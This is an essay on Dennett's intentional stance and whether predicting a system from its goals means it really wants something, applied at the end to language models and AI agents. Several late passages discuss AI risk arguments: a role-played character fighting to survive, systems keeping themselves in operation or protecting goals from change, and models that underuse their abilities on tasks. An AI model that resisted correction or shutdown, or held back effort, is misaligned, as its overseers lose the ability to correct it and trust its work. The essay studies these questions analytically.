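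The same method works for a program that calculates further ahead, and it can predict odd moves. In 1973 the computer scientist Hans Berliner described what he called the horizon effect. A program with a fixed search limit calculates that it is about to lose a bishop. It gives away a pawn to force a reply, then another, until the loss of the bishop lies beyond the last move it examines. It calculates that it has saved the bishop, but it will lose the bishop as well as the pawns. The goal of winning does not explain these sacrifices on its own.

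Stich discusses "imperfect intentional systems", which have specified deficiencies in memory, reasoning or something else. We could find out by experiment which set of deficiencies best predicts the behavior of a given person or species. Dennett was wary of building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief. He compared it to a chess rule that counts a game as legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. His objection is fair against a theory that only sets how many mistakes to allow. But if we know a chess program's search limit, we know which mistakes to expect and can check this against its moves.

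The predictions are the same whether we call the result an imperfect intentional system or a mixture of the intentional and design stances.

### When to switch

The softmax rule already allows for scattered mistakes, so a few of them are no reason to look for a mechanism. But when $\beta$ is positive, the rule always makes the best option the most likely one, so it can't explain why a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one, as in the card puzzle.

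Children's arithmetic is a good place to look for such patterns. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many wrong answers in subtraction come from consistently following a faulty procedure. One common fault is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, even when the larger digit is on the bottom. A boy who does this will get 25 minus 12 right, but for 25 minus 17 he will get 12 instead of 8. If he sells lemonade for 17 cents, he will give 4 cents too much change for every quarter. We could not predict that error by assuming he was dishonest or careless, but we can predict it, and his future mistakes, from the procedure he follows.

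Another sign is that success depends on how the problem is presented. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version of the card puzzle in which they had to check whether people drinking beer were over 19. Each card showed either a person's drink or their age. Of 40 students, 29 solved this version, but none solved an abstract version with the same logical form. If students had simply been bad at this kind of logic, or hadn't wanted the right answer, they should have done about equally badly on both. To predict how they will do on a third version, we need to know what makes the drinking rule easier.

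### Adding limits to a model

Formal models can include limits like these when they calculate how good an action seems to the agent:

$$U_h(a,g) = \sum_s b(s)\,V_h(s,a,g)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to being in situation $s$, and $V_h(s,a,g)$ is the utility that action $a$ would bring under goal $g$ within the next $h$ steps if the agent were in $s$. We then replace the ordinary expected utility in the softmax rule with $U_h$. The blindfold player is wrong about which square White's rook is on, and $b$ represents that mistaken belief. The simple chess program has $h = 1$.

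Models can also include biases in how people value things. Suppose Smith's enjoyment of the chocolate is worth 4 and the hives, which start a day later, are worth −10. He divides the value of anything $D$ days away by $1 + 2D$. At the checkout, buying the chocolate is worth 4 − 10/3, or about 0.67, so he buys it. A week earlier, the same purchase was worth 4/15 − 10/17, or about −0.32. We can predict that he will leave chocolate off an order for next week but take a bar when he is standing in front of it. If he discounted the future by the same proportion each day, his preference would not reverse as the purchase got closer.

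Every limit on reasoning that we add to the model gives us another way to explain mistakes. Suppose a player tries six chess puzzles, each with four plausible moves. Three require her to see one move ahead, and three require her to see further. She solves two of the one-move puzzles and gets the rest wrong. There are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sets of answers.

| What we assume about her | Answers explained | Sets of answers that would fit |
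|---|---|---|
| She always finds the best move | 2 of 6 | 1 |
| She sees one move ahead, and may play anything on the harder puzzles | 5 of 6 | 64 |
| She may also slip on one easy puzzle | 6 of 6 | 640 |
| She may also have any false belief about where the pieces are | 6 of 6 | 4,096 |

The third description explains all her answers, but it would also fit about 16% of people who chose their moves at random. The last description would fit anyone's answers, so the fact that it fits hers is not evidence for it. As the previous section explained, we can reconcile any behavior with any goal if we are free to invent enough mistakes.

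A limit weakens the test much less if it lets us predict exactly which wrong move the agent will make. The simple chess program's limit normally allows only one move per puzzle, so only one set of answers would fit. If we tried five such limits and kept the best, at most five sets would fit. We can also estimate a limit from some puzzles and then use it unchanged to predict the answers to others.

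In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the certain amount. They also asked them to choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. This is the same choice with both probabilities divided by four, so anyone who maximizes expected utility should prefer the 3,000 in both cases or in neither. Only 35% chose the 3,000 the second time.

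Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory attributes the change to a bias: people give extra weight to certainty. By their 1992 estimates, people treat an 80% chance as though it were about 61%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%. They also value an amount of money at roughly that amount to the power 0.88. This makes the certain 3,000 worth 1,148 and the 80% chance of 4,000 worth 898. In the second choice, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 386 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 334.

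Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to explain the choices from 1979, so those choices can't test it. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. Of the 13 contrasts between questions, 12 came out as in 1979, though the effects were often weaker. The bias predicted shifts in a group's choices better than expected utility did, but it is less useful for predicting what one person will choose, since even in 1979 a fifth of the participants turned down the certain 3,000.

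## Whether good predictions justify saying the system wants something

A goal can predict a system's behavior well without accurately describing what produces it. Similarly, prospect theory uses a formula that raises sums of money to the power 0.88 to predict how people's choices shift, but few people suppose that somebody choosing between two bets is doing that calculation.

We might conclude from a description's successful predictions that it is useful, that it is true, or that it will also work in new conditions. These are different conclusions. For example, a navigator can find her position at sea by treating the stars as lights on a huge sphere that turns around the Earth about once a day. This picture is useful even though the sphere doesn't exist. It will work just as well next year and in other oceans, but it would eventually fail aboard a spacecraft bound for another star, because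 the constellations would change shape.

We can show that attributing a goal to a system is useful just by comparing goal-based predictions, and the effort of making them, with the alternatives. To show that the attribution is true, we also need to know what it takes for a system to want something. Relying on it in new conditions requires a reason to think that whatever made the predictions work will still be there.

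Dennett imagines that astrology does predict how some people behave. We could call these people astrological systems and learn the method from astrologers' books. But we would still want to know why it worked, and the astrologers might have no idea.

### Dennett's case that predictability is enough

Dennett combines two common views about belief. The first is that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal condition that an observer can only guess at from outside. The second is that it is like having style or talent, which depends partly on the observer's interests. Dennett holds that whether somebody has a belief is an objective matter, but that we can recognize it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well the stance predicts.

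Daniel Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. A system has a particular belief if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behavior. By this standard, if we can best predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants checkmate, it does want checkmate.

In earlier work Dennett seemed to treat beliefs and desires as fictions. Stich quotes him calling them "idealized fictions" that help us predict and explain action, and "abstracta", meaning things we calculate with rather than parts we expect to find. Dennett also compared them to centers of gravity. Conscious Entities' *The Stance Scanned* (2015) explains that centers of gravity help us predict how things will behave but are not extra physical entities.

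The comparison helps explain why Dennett denies that wants are mere fictions. If a truck's wheels are 2 meters apart and its center of gravity is 1.5 meters above the ground, it will tip over on a sideways slope of about 34°. Loading the roof so that the center of gravity rises to 2 meters lowers that angle to about 27°. The center of gravity may be in empty air, but a driver who thinks it is only 1 meter up will expect to be safe at any angle below 45° and may roll the truck. The truck and its load determine where the center of gravity is, even though it isn't a component. Dennett thinks the same about wants, and the bits saved by a real pattern are objective in the same way.

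This realism has limits. When people deceive themselves, as with the boy who gave the wrong change, there may be no exact belief to attribute. Dennett compares such cases to a partly melted amplifier, which no longer has a correct wiring diagram.

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, object that nobody can "make facts out of stances". Suppose forests prevent soil erosion. We could add that Father Erosion wants to wash the soil away and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him, but this story wouldn't affect whether preventing erosion is what forest cover is for. They were criticizing Dennett's talk of what Mother Nature had in mind, but they meant the point to apply generally.

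Dennett can agree that taking a stance doesn't create facts, since the pattern in the system's behavior is there whether or not anybody looks for it. In "True Believers" he called any system that the intentional strategy predicts well a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". But he made his position harder to defend in 1987, when he described an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs or desires.

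Bennett offers a way to reconcile these claims by distinguishing whether somebody wants something from whether there are things called desires. We can truly say that a man moved house for his daughter's sake without thinking that the world contains sakes. Similarly, a player may really want to win even if nothing in her head is a desire to win. We only need the claim that she wants to win to predict her moves.

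### Fodor's demand for inner causes

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a system has beliefs and desires only if it contains inner representations that cause its behavior, so predicting that behavior accurately is not enough. Egan writes in *How to Think about Mental Content* that a representation has meaning and is physically real, which allows it to cause things.

Fodor's argument starts from ordinary explanations. A woman goes to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some there. Fodor took this "because" to be causal, so the belief and the desire must be physically real to make her legs move. Their effect must also depend on what they are about, since a desire for milk combines with a belief about milk to send her to the fridge, but not with a belief about rain. Fodor explained this by proposing a language of thought, in which the brain stores and combines symbols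 somewhat as a computer does. On this view, a system without inner representations would have no wants, even if we could predict its behavior by treating it as though it did.

Dennett replied that Fodor was confusing a pattern in behavior with a hypothesis about what produces it. In a review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, he reported a programmer's comment that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The comment was true in a useful sense, since it helped predict the program's play, but no part of the program represented this goal, and the habit came from rules about other things.

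Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that he required explicit representations only for the thoughts that take part in producing the behavior. The program presumably represents the position and the moves it is evaluating, but bringing the queen out early isn't one of the thoughts that produce its play. This is a fair defense of his theory, but it also means that a goal can predict a system's behavior well even when nothing inside the system corresponds to it.

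Stich recounts another of Dennett's examples, in which engineers build two robots, Ruth and Sally, to act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as we like. Sally's program computes the same actions differently, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. We can predict what all three will do equally well from Mary's beliefs and desires, but to predict how long Sally will take to answer, we need to know how her program works.

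*Get Real* (Dennett, 1994) suggests a test for anyone who thinks predictability isn't enough. Dennett was working with MIT engineers on Cog, a humanoid robot. He thought they would shrug at a philosopher who said Cog lacked "intrinsic intentionality" (states with real meaning of their own), unless the philosopher could show that this would make Cog blunder about or fail to learn. Fodor's demand does better on this test than the complaint about intrinsic meaning, because how a robot represents things can affect its speed and its mistakes.

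It remains unclear whether a want has to be a separate cause. We can say that a truck tipped over because its center of gravity was too high, although a center of gravity doesn't push on anything. Dennett can explain actions by wants in the same way. But people often lose one want and keep the rest. If a woman stops wanting milk after an illness and otherwise behaves as before, we naturally think that something specific in her brain has changed. Dennett's account allows for such a change but gives no reason to expect it.

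### Block's machine that looks up its replies

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold an hour's conversation without thinking. Its programmers first list every conversation that can be typed within an hour and in which one side's replies make sense. To keep those replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. It repeats this for each later remark, using the stored conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

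The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His argument is about intelligence, but a similar one applies to wants. An interrogator might predict the replies by supposing that Aunt Bertha is getting tired and wants to go home. If nothing in the machine wants to go home, wanting something must involve more than being predictable in this way.

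Dennett's best reply is that no such machine could exist. Block himself estimates that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 sensible sentences then has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, but it would still need about 10⁷⁵ replies to cover five remarks and 10⁹⁰ to cover six. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store the replies for six remarks even at one atom per reply.

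Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a critic responds by requiring an intelligent system to avoid searches that grow out of control, Block points out that the critic has accepted his conclusion, since this requirement makes intelligence depend on how the system works inside.

I think this is also a problem for Dennett's strict formula. Bennett quotes him accepting that confirming a "much too simple" mechanical explanation gives us evidence against the intentional one. If so, predictability from outside isn't quite all that matters. Dennett must either grant that the imaginary table has wants or add a condition on how the behavior comes about.

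*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument for a different reason. It claims that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. One possible difference in behavior is that a machine with a finished list can't discuss this morning's news. Block had considered that objection and replied that a system can be intelligent without knowing about current events. The programmers could make the machine imitate a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

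Although the conversation machine is impossible, tables are possible for narrower tasks, such as the chess endings mentioned earlier. People have computed and stored complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces, covering more than 400 trillion positions.

### Peacocke's remote-controlled puppet

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagined a human-looking body that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of instructions that make the body act as a typical person would, given any past history and present stimulation. Peacocke concluded that the body still has no beliefs or desires, because of how its behavior comes about.

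Remote control by itself doesn't show that a system lacks beliefs and desires. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978), surgeons put his brain in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. His body goes underground to recover a warhead while his brain stays in another city. The radio link gives us no reason to think that Dennett has lost his beliefs and desires, so on his account we should consider the body and whatever controls it as one system. If the controller in Peacocke's example is a giant table, the case is the same as Block's machine, and the same reply about size applies.

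The puppet raises a further difficulty if a person controls it. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because somebody at the other end hears the questions. The intelligence belongs to that person, not to the radio. Suppose an actor operates a puppet that plays a man who is afraid of dogs. We can predict that the puppet will cross the street when a dog approaches, although the actor may love dogs and want only his wages. The prediction may fail if his shift ends while a dog is approaching, because he may stop operating the puppet.

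Block's example of a chess player named Jones shows that this can matter for prediction. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then the second's reply against the first, and so on. Each grandmaster can predict Jones's moves by assuming that Jones is a brilliant player who wants to win, because the moves really come from the other grandmaster. But Jones will always score exactly one point from the two games, since a win on one board means a loss on the other, and if one grandmaster leaves, Jones won't know what to play against the one who remains.

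Dennett's reply explains why the radio shouldn't worry us, but it doesn't give a general rule for deciding where a system ends. A goal may predict a body's behavior very well even though the goal belongs to someone else.

### From success to inner structure

Because complete tables quickly become too large, success in many settings can tell us something about what is inside a system. Suppose a robot looks for cheese in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. There are 180 places where a wall could separate two neighboring squares, so there are 2¹⁸⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴, possible layouts. The robot can start in any of the 100 squares, and the cheese can be in any of the other 99. A table with one move for each case would need:

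$$2^{180} \times 100 \times 99 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{58} \text{ entries}$$

The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 100 million entries. A short program can do the same job. It labels the cheese's square 0, every square one step away 1, every square two steps away 2, and so on until it reaches the robot. The robot then moves to a neighboring square with a lower number. Labeling 100 squares takes almost no time.

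The argument depends on how we choose the mazes. If we test the robot only on 1,000 mazes that its maker knew about, each with a solution of about 20 moves, a table of the solutions could fit in 5 kilobytes. But if we choose the mazes at random after the robot is finished, even a table that covered 10²⁴ cases would have less than a 1 in 10³⁴ chance of including any particular new one. If the robot still takes short routes to the cheese, its moves must depend on something that carries information about where the cheese is.

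We can't tell from this what form that information takes. The robot might store a map and the cheese's coordinates, or a trained neural network might spread the information over thousands of numerical settings. The robot might even have no map or stored destination. Suppose the smell of cheese spreads along the open passages and weakens with every step from its source. A robot that always moves to the neighboring square with the strongest smell will reach the cheese in every maze that has a route to it. The smell gives this robot most of the information that the other robot computes by numbering squares. This robot would fail Bennett's unity condition, because one simple rule covers all its behavior, yet it succeeds in as many mazes as the planner.

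Dennett thinks an argument similar to the one from table size gives us good reason to look for structure in the brain. When engineers try to make a system even ten percent more capable, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain has a limited number of cells, yet it is fast, reliable and able to learn almost without limit, so it must have some efficient way of representing things. Human language is the only such system we know, and he summarizes the argument for a language of thought as "what else could it be?" But he warns that every model of this kind up to then had also run into an explosion of possibilities. The smell-following robot is another reason for caution, since people may overlook a simple alternative even for an easy task.

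Dennett also mentions McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking. Someone can encode an English message by replacing each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, but by the usual estimate, only one normally turns a coded message of around 28 letters into sensible English. Similarly, the more varied a system's behavior is, the harder it should be to find two completely different interpretations that both fit. But a codebreaker has to assume that the message makes sense, much as we have to assume that an agent is reasonably competent. Even if she reads every word correctly, she won't know whether the sender used a printed table, a pair of rotating discs or his memory.

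### Whether a goal will hold in new conditions

Rohin Shah raised the problem of new conditions in response to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. That post recommends asking how well we can predict an AI system by treating it as an agent, instead of arguing about whether it really is one. Shah accepted this as an account of what people mean by agency, but he didn't think it could support the argument that AI might cause human extinction.

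The argument is that an AI system will do something quite unlike anything it has done before, and the usual explanation is that it will pursue the wrong goal. Shah asked why we should expect such a goal to keep predicting the system's behavior. The goal may have predicted it in every situation we have observed, but none of those situations involved human extinction. He thought we need other evidence to justify the prediction, such as how the system works, what behavior its training tends to produce, or how earlier trends are likely to continue.

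The post's author replied that we could require a goal description to also predict behavior in conditions unlike those we used to choose it. Such a description would probably have to reflect the actual causes of the behavior, so we would need further assumptions about the system's design and training. The author agreed that the intentional stance isn't enough to establish the risk, but still considered it the right starting point for saying what an agent is.

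The two mostly agree about what evidence we need. Requiring a description to generalize makes it a stronger claim but gives us no reason to believe it. If a builder promises that his bridge will hold trucks twice as heavy as any that have crossed it, he still has to test the bridge or explain its construction.

Two robots can find cheese in a maze by different mechanisms. One, the planner, locates the cheese with a camera and works out the shortest route. The other, the smell-follower, moves toward the strongest smell. If the smell weakens by the same proportion with every step, and both robots break ties in the same way, they will make the same moves in every maze with fresh cheese in plain view. No number of these tests can distinguish them, and "it wants the cheese" predicts the moves of both perfectly.

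| What we put in the maze | Planner | Smell-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh cheese in plain view | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese |
| Cheese in a sealed glass jar, with a cheese-scented candle elsewhere | Goes to the jar | Goes to the candle |
| Cheese under a thin cloth, with a realistic photograph of cheese elsewhere | Goes to the photograph | Goes to the cheese |

Neither robot always goes to the cheese. We could still say that both want cheese but sometimes have false beliefs about where it is. That works well for a robot's first encounter with a candle or a photograph. But if the smell-follower still goes to the candle after a thousand visits, the false belief explains little, and we would predict better by saying that the robot goes wherever the smell is strongest.

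We can often run these tests before we rely on a robot. Shah's problem arises when we can't, perhaps because the situation is too dangerous to create or we don't know what it will be like. His three kinds of evidence can then help. If we examine the robot and find no camera, we can predict that it will go to the candle. If its makers trained it with odorless plastic cheese and it still succeeded, it must be using something besides smell. If nine of the ten previous models from the same factory followed smell, we might start with a probability of about 0.9 that this one does too.

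Past behavior is always consistent with more than one prediction, but we can treat some of those predictions as unlikely. A robot might go to the cheese on its first 10,000 runs and avoid it ever after, and watching those runs wouldn't rule that out. But to describe such a robot, we have to specify when it will change, and picking one number out of 10,000 takes about 13 extra bits. Unless we know of a reason for the change, we can treat it as unlikely. We can't dismiss the smell-follower in the same way, because "it goes to what smells like cheese" is no more complicated than "it goes to what looks like cheese".

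Shah's objection is strongest when the new conditions are very different from any we have observed. A goal can still support modest extrapolation. Suppose we chose a goal based on a robot's behavior in small mazes, and it then correctly predicted what the robot did in large mazes, in the dark, and after we moved the cheese. We would have some reason to trust it in a large, dark maze, but much less in a situation where smell and sight point in different directions for the first time.

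### Feelings, responsibility and moral standing

Even if a system has a goal and will keep it in new conditions, this doesn't show that the system feels anything. Block recounts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. We can also imagine perfect actors who feel no pain but wince, complain and pull their hands away from the fire. Assuming that both groups want to avoid painful things would let us predict the actors' behavior but not the spartans'.

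Responsibility also requires more than wants. We can predict a dog's behavior very well from what it wants, but we don't hold it responsible for stealing a sausage. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett argues that if people couldn't truly be said to want or believe anything, they couldn't act responsibly or know right from wrong. This makes wants and beliefs necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), Dennett added further requirements for being a person, including the ability to treat others as having beliefs and desires, the use of language and a special kind of self-consciousness.

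Whether a system wants something may bear on its moral standing, because some philosophers think that frustrating a desire is bad in itself. On Dennett's account, a chess program that loses has failed to get what it wanted. If every such desire mattered morally, we would do the program a small wrong each time we beat it. Anyone who finds this absurd has to explain what else a desire needs before it matters morally. If it needs feeling, then our success in predicting the program's moves doesn't help us decide whether its desires matter.

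## Applying the tests to language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train it to predict text that people wrote, then train it further to answer questions and complete tasks. People often say that such a model wants to help or to pass a test. To check such a claim, we first have to decide which system it is about.

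### Which system has the goal?

Suppose a shop owner uses a language model to sell a secondhand bicycle online. She tells it to play Max, a cheerful salesman, and to accept no less than $200. A program gives the model each buyer's messages, posts its replies and lets it edit the advertisement. When a buyer offers $180, Max replies that he can't go that low because his rent is due on Friday.

| System | Goal we might attribute | What would change it |
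|---|---|---|
| Max, the character | To earn enough for his rent | The next line of his story |
| The network with its instructions and tools | To sell the bicycle for at least $200 | New instructions from the owner |
| The trained network | None about bicycles | Further training |

Max's rent helps us predict what he will say if the buyer asks about his landlord. But if the owner lowers the minimum to $150, we should expect Max to accept $180, even though his rent hasn't changed. To predict the sale, we need to know the goal of the whole system. The buyer may be using the same network to haggle for her, and in that role it will argue for a lower price. The network is playing a role, like the actor who operated the puppet that was afraid of dogs, and we can learn little from that role about what, if anything, the network itself wants.

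We could attribute a goal to the network only if we found something that stayed the same across many roles. If the network refused to hide a cracked frame when it played the seller, and refused to invent a crack when it played the buyer, we could reasonably predict that it would avoid lying in other roles.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that we understand chatbots as playing roles. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions consistently. But if the player regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Unlike a person, the network hadn't settled on an object at the start. Likewise, we shouldn't assume that Max needed money for rent before the text mentioned it.

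Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a model role-playing a character who fights to survive could still do serious harm if it had the means to act, such as an email account.

Some people who discuss AI risk go further and say that a network with no goals can be part of a system that has them. On this view, the network only answers questions like "what should we do next to sell the bicycle?" The program around it keeps asking, carries out the answers and reports the results, so the two together will keep trying until somebody buys the bicycle. This description of the bicycle seller seems right to me. We should consider the whole system when predicting what the seller will do, but to predict the behavior of the next product built on the same network, we need to know which tendencies the network keeps in every role.

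### Why capable systems might want things

In *Learning to Want*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI systems for difficult tasks tends to make them want things. They limit this claim to behavior (see the opening section).

*The Road to Wanting* compares a driver who memorizes the turns for each trip with one who learns the street map. A town with 1,000 intersections has 999,000 pairs of starting points and destinations, so the first driver has far more to learn and will get lost at the first closed road. The paper argues that training on many varied tasks should likewise favor systems that model the world, predict the consequences of actions and search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares think this happens gradually. They point out that larger brains use more energy, so mice would not have evolved brains larger than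 a spider's unless a little planning was already useful.

Soares claimed in 2023 that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to behave as though one wants things are more or less the same. Unexpected events keep disrupting long plans, and nobody can write down a response to each one in advance. For example, a research project with 20 successive experiments, each with three possible results, could go in about 3.5 billion ways. A system that reliably finishes such a project has to keep finding new routes to the same outcome. Soares added that the system doesn't have to want the particular outcome its developers trained it to achieve.

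One objection is that this argument switches between two kinds of wanting. A model that proposes good plans for whatever we ask, and adjusts them when something goes wrong, wants things in Soares's sense. But we can change what it wants by asking for something else. The danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe comes from goals we can't replace so easily.

I think this objection identifies the main gap in the argument. The research project shows why a capable system must keep pursuing a result once it has started, but not that the system will have the same goal in its next project or object if somebody cancels this one.

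### Disputing the prediction or the word

*Computers Don't Want*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, mostly disputes the word "want". Fortnow thinks of a computer as a machine that follows simple instructions and has no desires. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like, and he warns against treating our inability to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he attributes this to its training.

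Fortnow is right that a program's complexity isn't evidence of a goal, as the double pendulum showed. But a chess program only follows instructions too, and its goal still helps us predict its moves. If we can't work out from the code what a system will do, we have more reason to look for another way to predict it. Fortnow does make one prediction, that hostile AI is less of a worry than people misusing AI or wrongly trusting it, but his argument that programs only follow instructions doesn't support it.

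The engineer Eric Drexler disputes the prediction in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He argues that evolution selected whole animals that survived and reproduced, so all of an animal's abilities developed to help keep it alive. Training instead adjusts a network's numerical settings to improve its performance on tasks, which don't include its own survival. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. He expects AI systems to have "responsive agency" by default, applying their intelligence to a task when somebody gives them one. For instance, a program that learned to win a game didn't learn to want to play.

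Drexler acknowledges that language models can reproduce people's efforts to survive and gain power when something in their context prompts it, because they learn from text by people who want these things. Certain kinds of training or commercial pressure could also produce more lasting goals. He thinks developers can avoid much of the risk by having separate systems propose plans, assess them and carry out limited tasks, while people make the decisions. An organization like that could pursue a goal for years even if none of its AI systems did.

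Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that training doesn't have to target survival, because a system that wants almost anything has a reason to stay in operation. Drexler answers that this is true only of systems that act on lasting goals of their own, and he doubts that AI systems will have such goals. Their disagreement is therefore about behavior, and we could in principle test it by changing a system's task and seeing whether it still pursues anything from the old one.

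Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, cites Drexler and objects that we use "goal" for two different things, the lasting drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets of programs. He also predicts that current language models will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. That is probably true of a network by itself, but a program that prompted it every minute would keep it active without changing the network.

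Changing Lanes' *Book Review* also disputes both. The book gives the example of a self-driving taxi that must learn to navigate any city. The reviewer accepts that the taxi would find a way around a closed road, but thinks it would do so because its design produces that output from that input, just as a chess program's design makes it defend its queen. He argues that the book never shows why general problem-solving should produce lasting goals that a system would protect from change. When he reposted the review in 2026, he added that an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had partly changed his mind. He called the result "not yet a goal" but a gesture toward one.

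| | Will capable systems work around obstacles to a task? | Will they have lasting goals that nobody assigned? | Should we say they want things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes, if they are capable enough | Yes, as a description of behavior |
| Fortnow | He accepts that they may seem to pursue goals | He worries less about this | No |
| Drexler | Yes | Not by default | No |
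| Changing Lanes | Yes, in the taxi's case | The book doesn't show it, though he now takes the idea more seriously | Not yet |

There is little disagreement in the first column, so evidence that an AI agent can finish a hard task won't settle much. We need to look instead at whether models do anything their task doesn't call for.

### How fully models use their abilities

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured whether models do their best at an assigned task. They scored goal-directedness as:

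$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. If two blocks are 9 and 8.5 cm tall, one reading of each will put them in the wrong order about 34% of the time. With nine readings of each, that falls to about 11%.

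To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues asked it separately to find the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that accurately every time. Suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower, the model would build a 17 cm tower using its full ability, and it actually builds one of 16.5 cm. Its score is its actual improvement over random choices, 1.5 cm, divided by the 2 cm improvement it could have made, or 0.75.

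They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each task and setting. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though the tasks were simple. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level it was capable of.

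The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model. But Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in their instructions. A model that stops measuring early may lack persistence, or it may have been trained to keep its answers short. The scores are also for models from early 2025 and may not apply to much more capable ones.

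*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on navigating grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the destination, did not significantly change the model's performance, which rules out simple habits such as preferring to go right.

The researchers then added a useless key. The model picked it up on 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it toward the key. In another maze, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, and the model collected the key on 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. This is a small example of behavior that the assigned goal doesn't predict. We could say that the model also wants keys, but its training on text in which players collect keys explains the same moves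 and gives us reason to think it might be drawn to coins and treasure chests too.

### Consistent preferences

Researchers have also asked models to choose between outcomes, which may reveal preferences that nobody put in the instructions. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to such choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports that the team found a better fit for larger models.

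The model they used gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which allows for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The system should then choose A over B 84% of the time, and B over C equally often. We can predict from those two results that it will choose A over C about 98% of the time. If it usually chose C over A, no utility function of this kind would fit all three results.

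*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this procedure with seven newer models, asking them to choose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. Random guessing would get about half right. These preferences are not trivial in the sense explained earlier, because the held-back choices could have contradicted them.

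A stable ranking of answers may still tell us little about what a model will do. A person could consistently say they prefer saving money to spending it and still spend everything they earn. The paper's subtitle, *A Utility-Behavior Gap in Large Language Models*, refers to this problem. To show that a model's ranking works as a goal, we would have to use it to predict something other than more answers, such as how hard the model works when its effort leads to an outcome it ranks highly.

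We should also compare the ranking with stronger alternatives than random guessing. If most of the training text describes peace as better than war, a network that reproduces common opinions will choose peace every time. We could check whether a ranking fitted to one model predicts another model's choices equally well. If it did, the ranking would mostly describe what the models had in common, perhaps the opinions in their training text.

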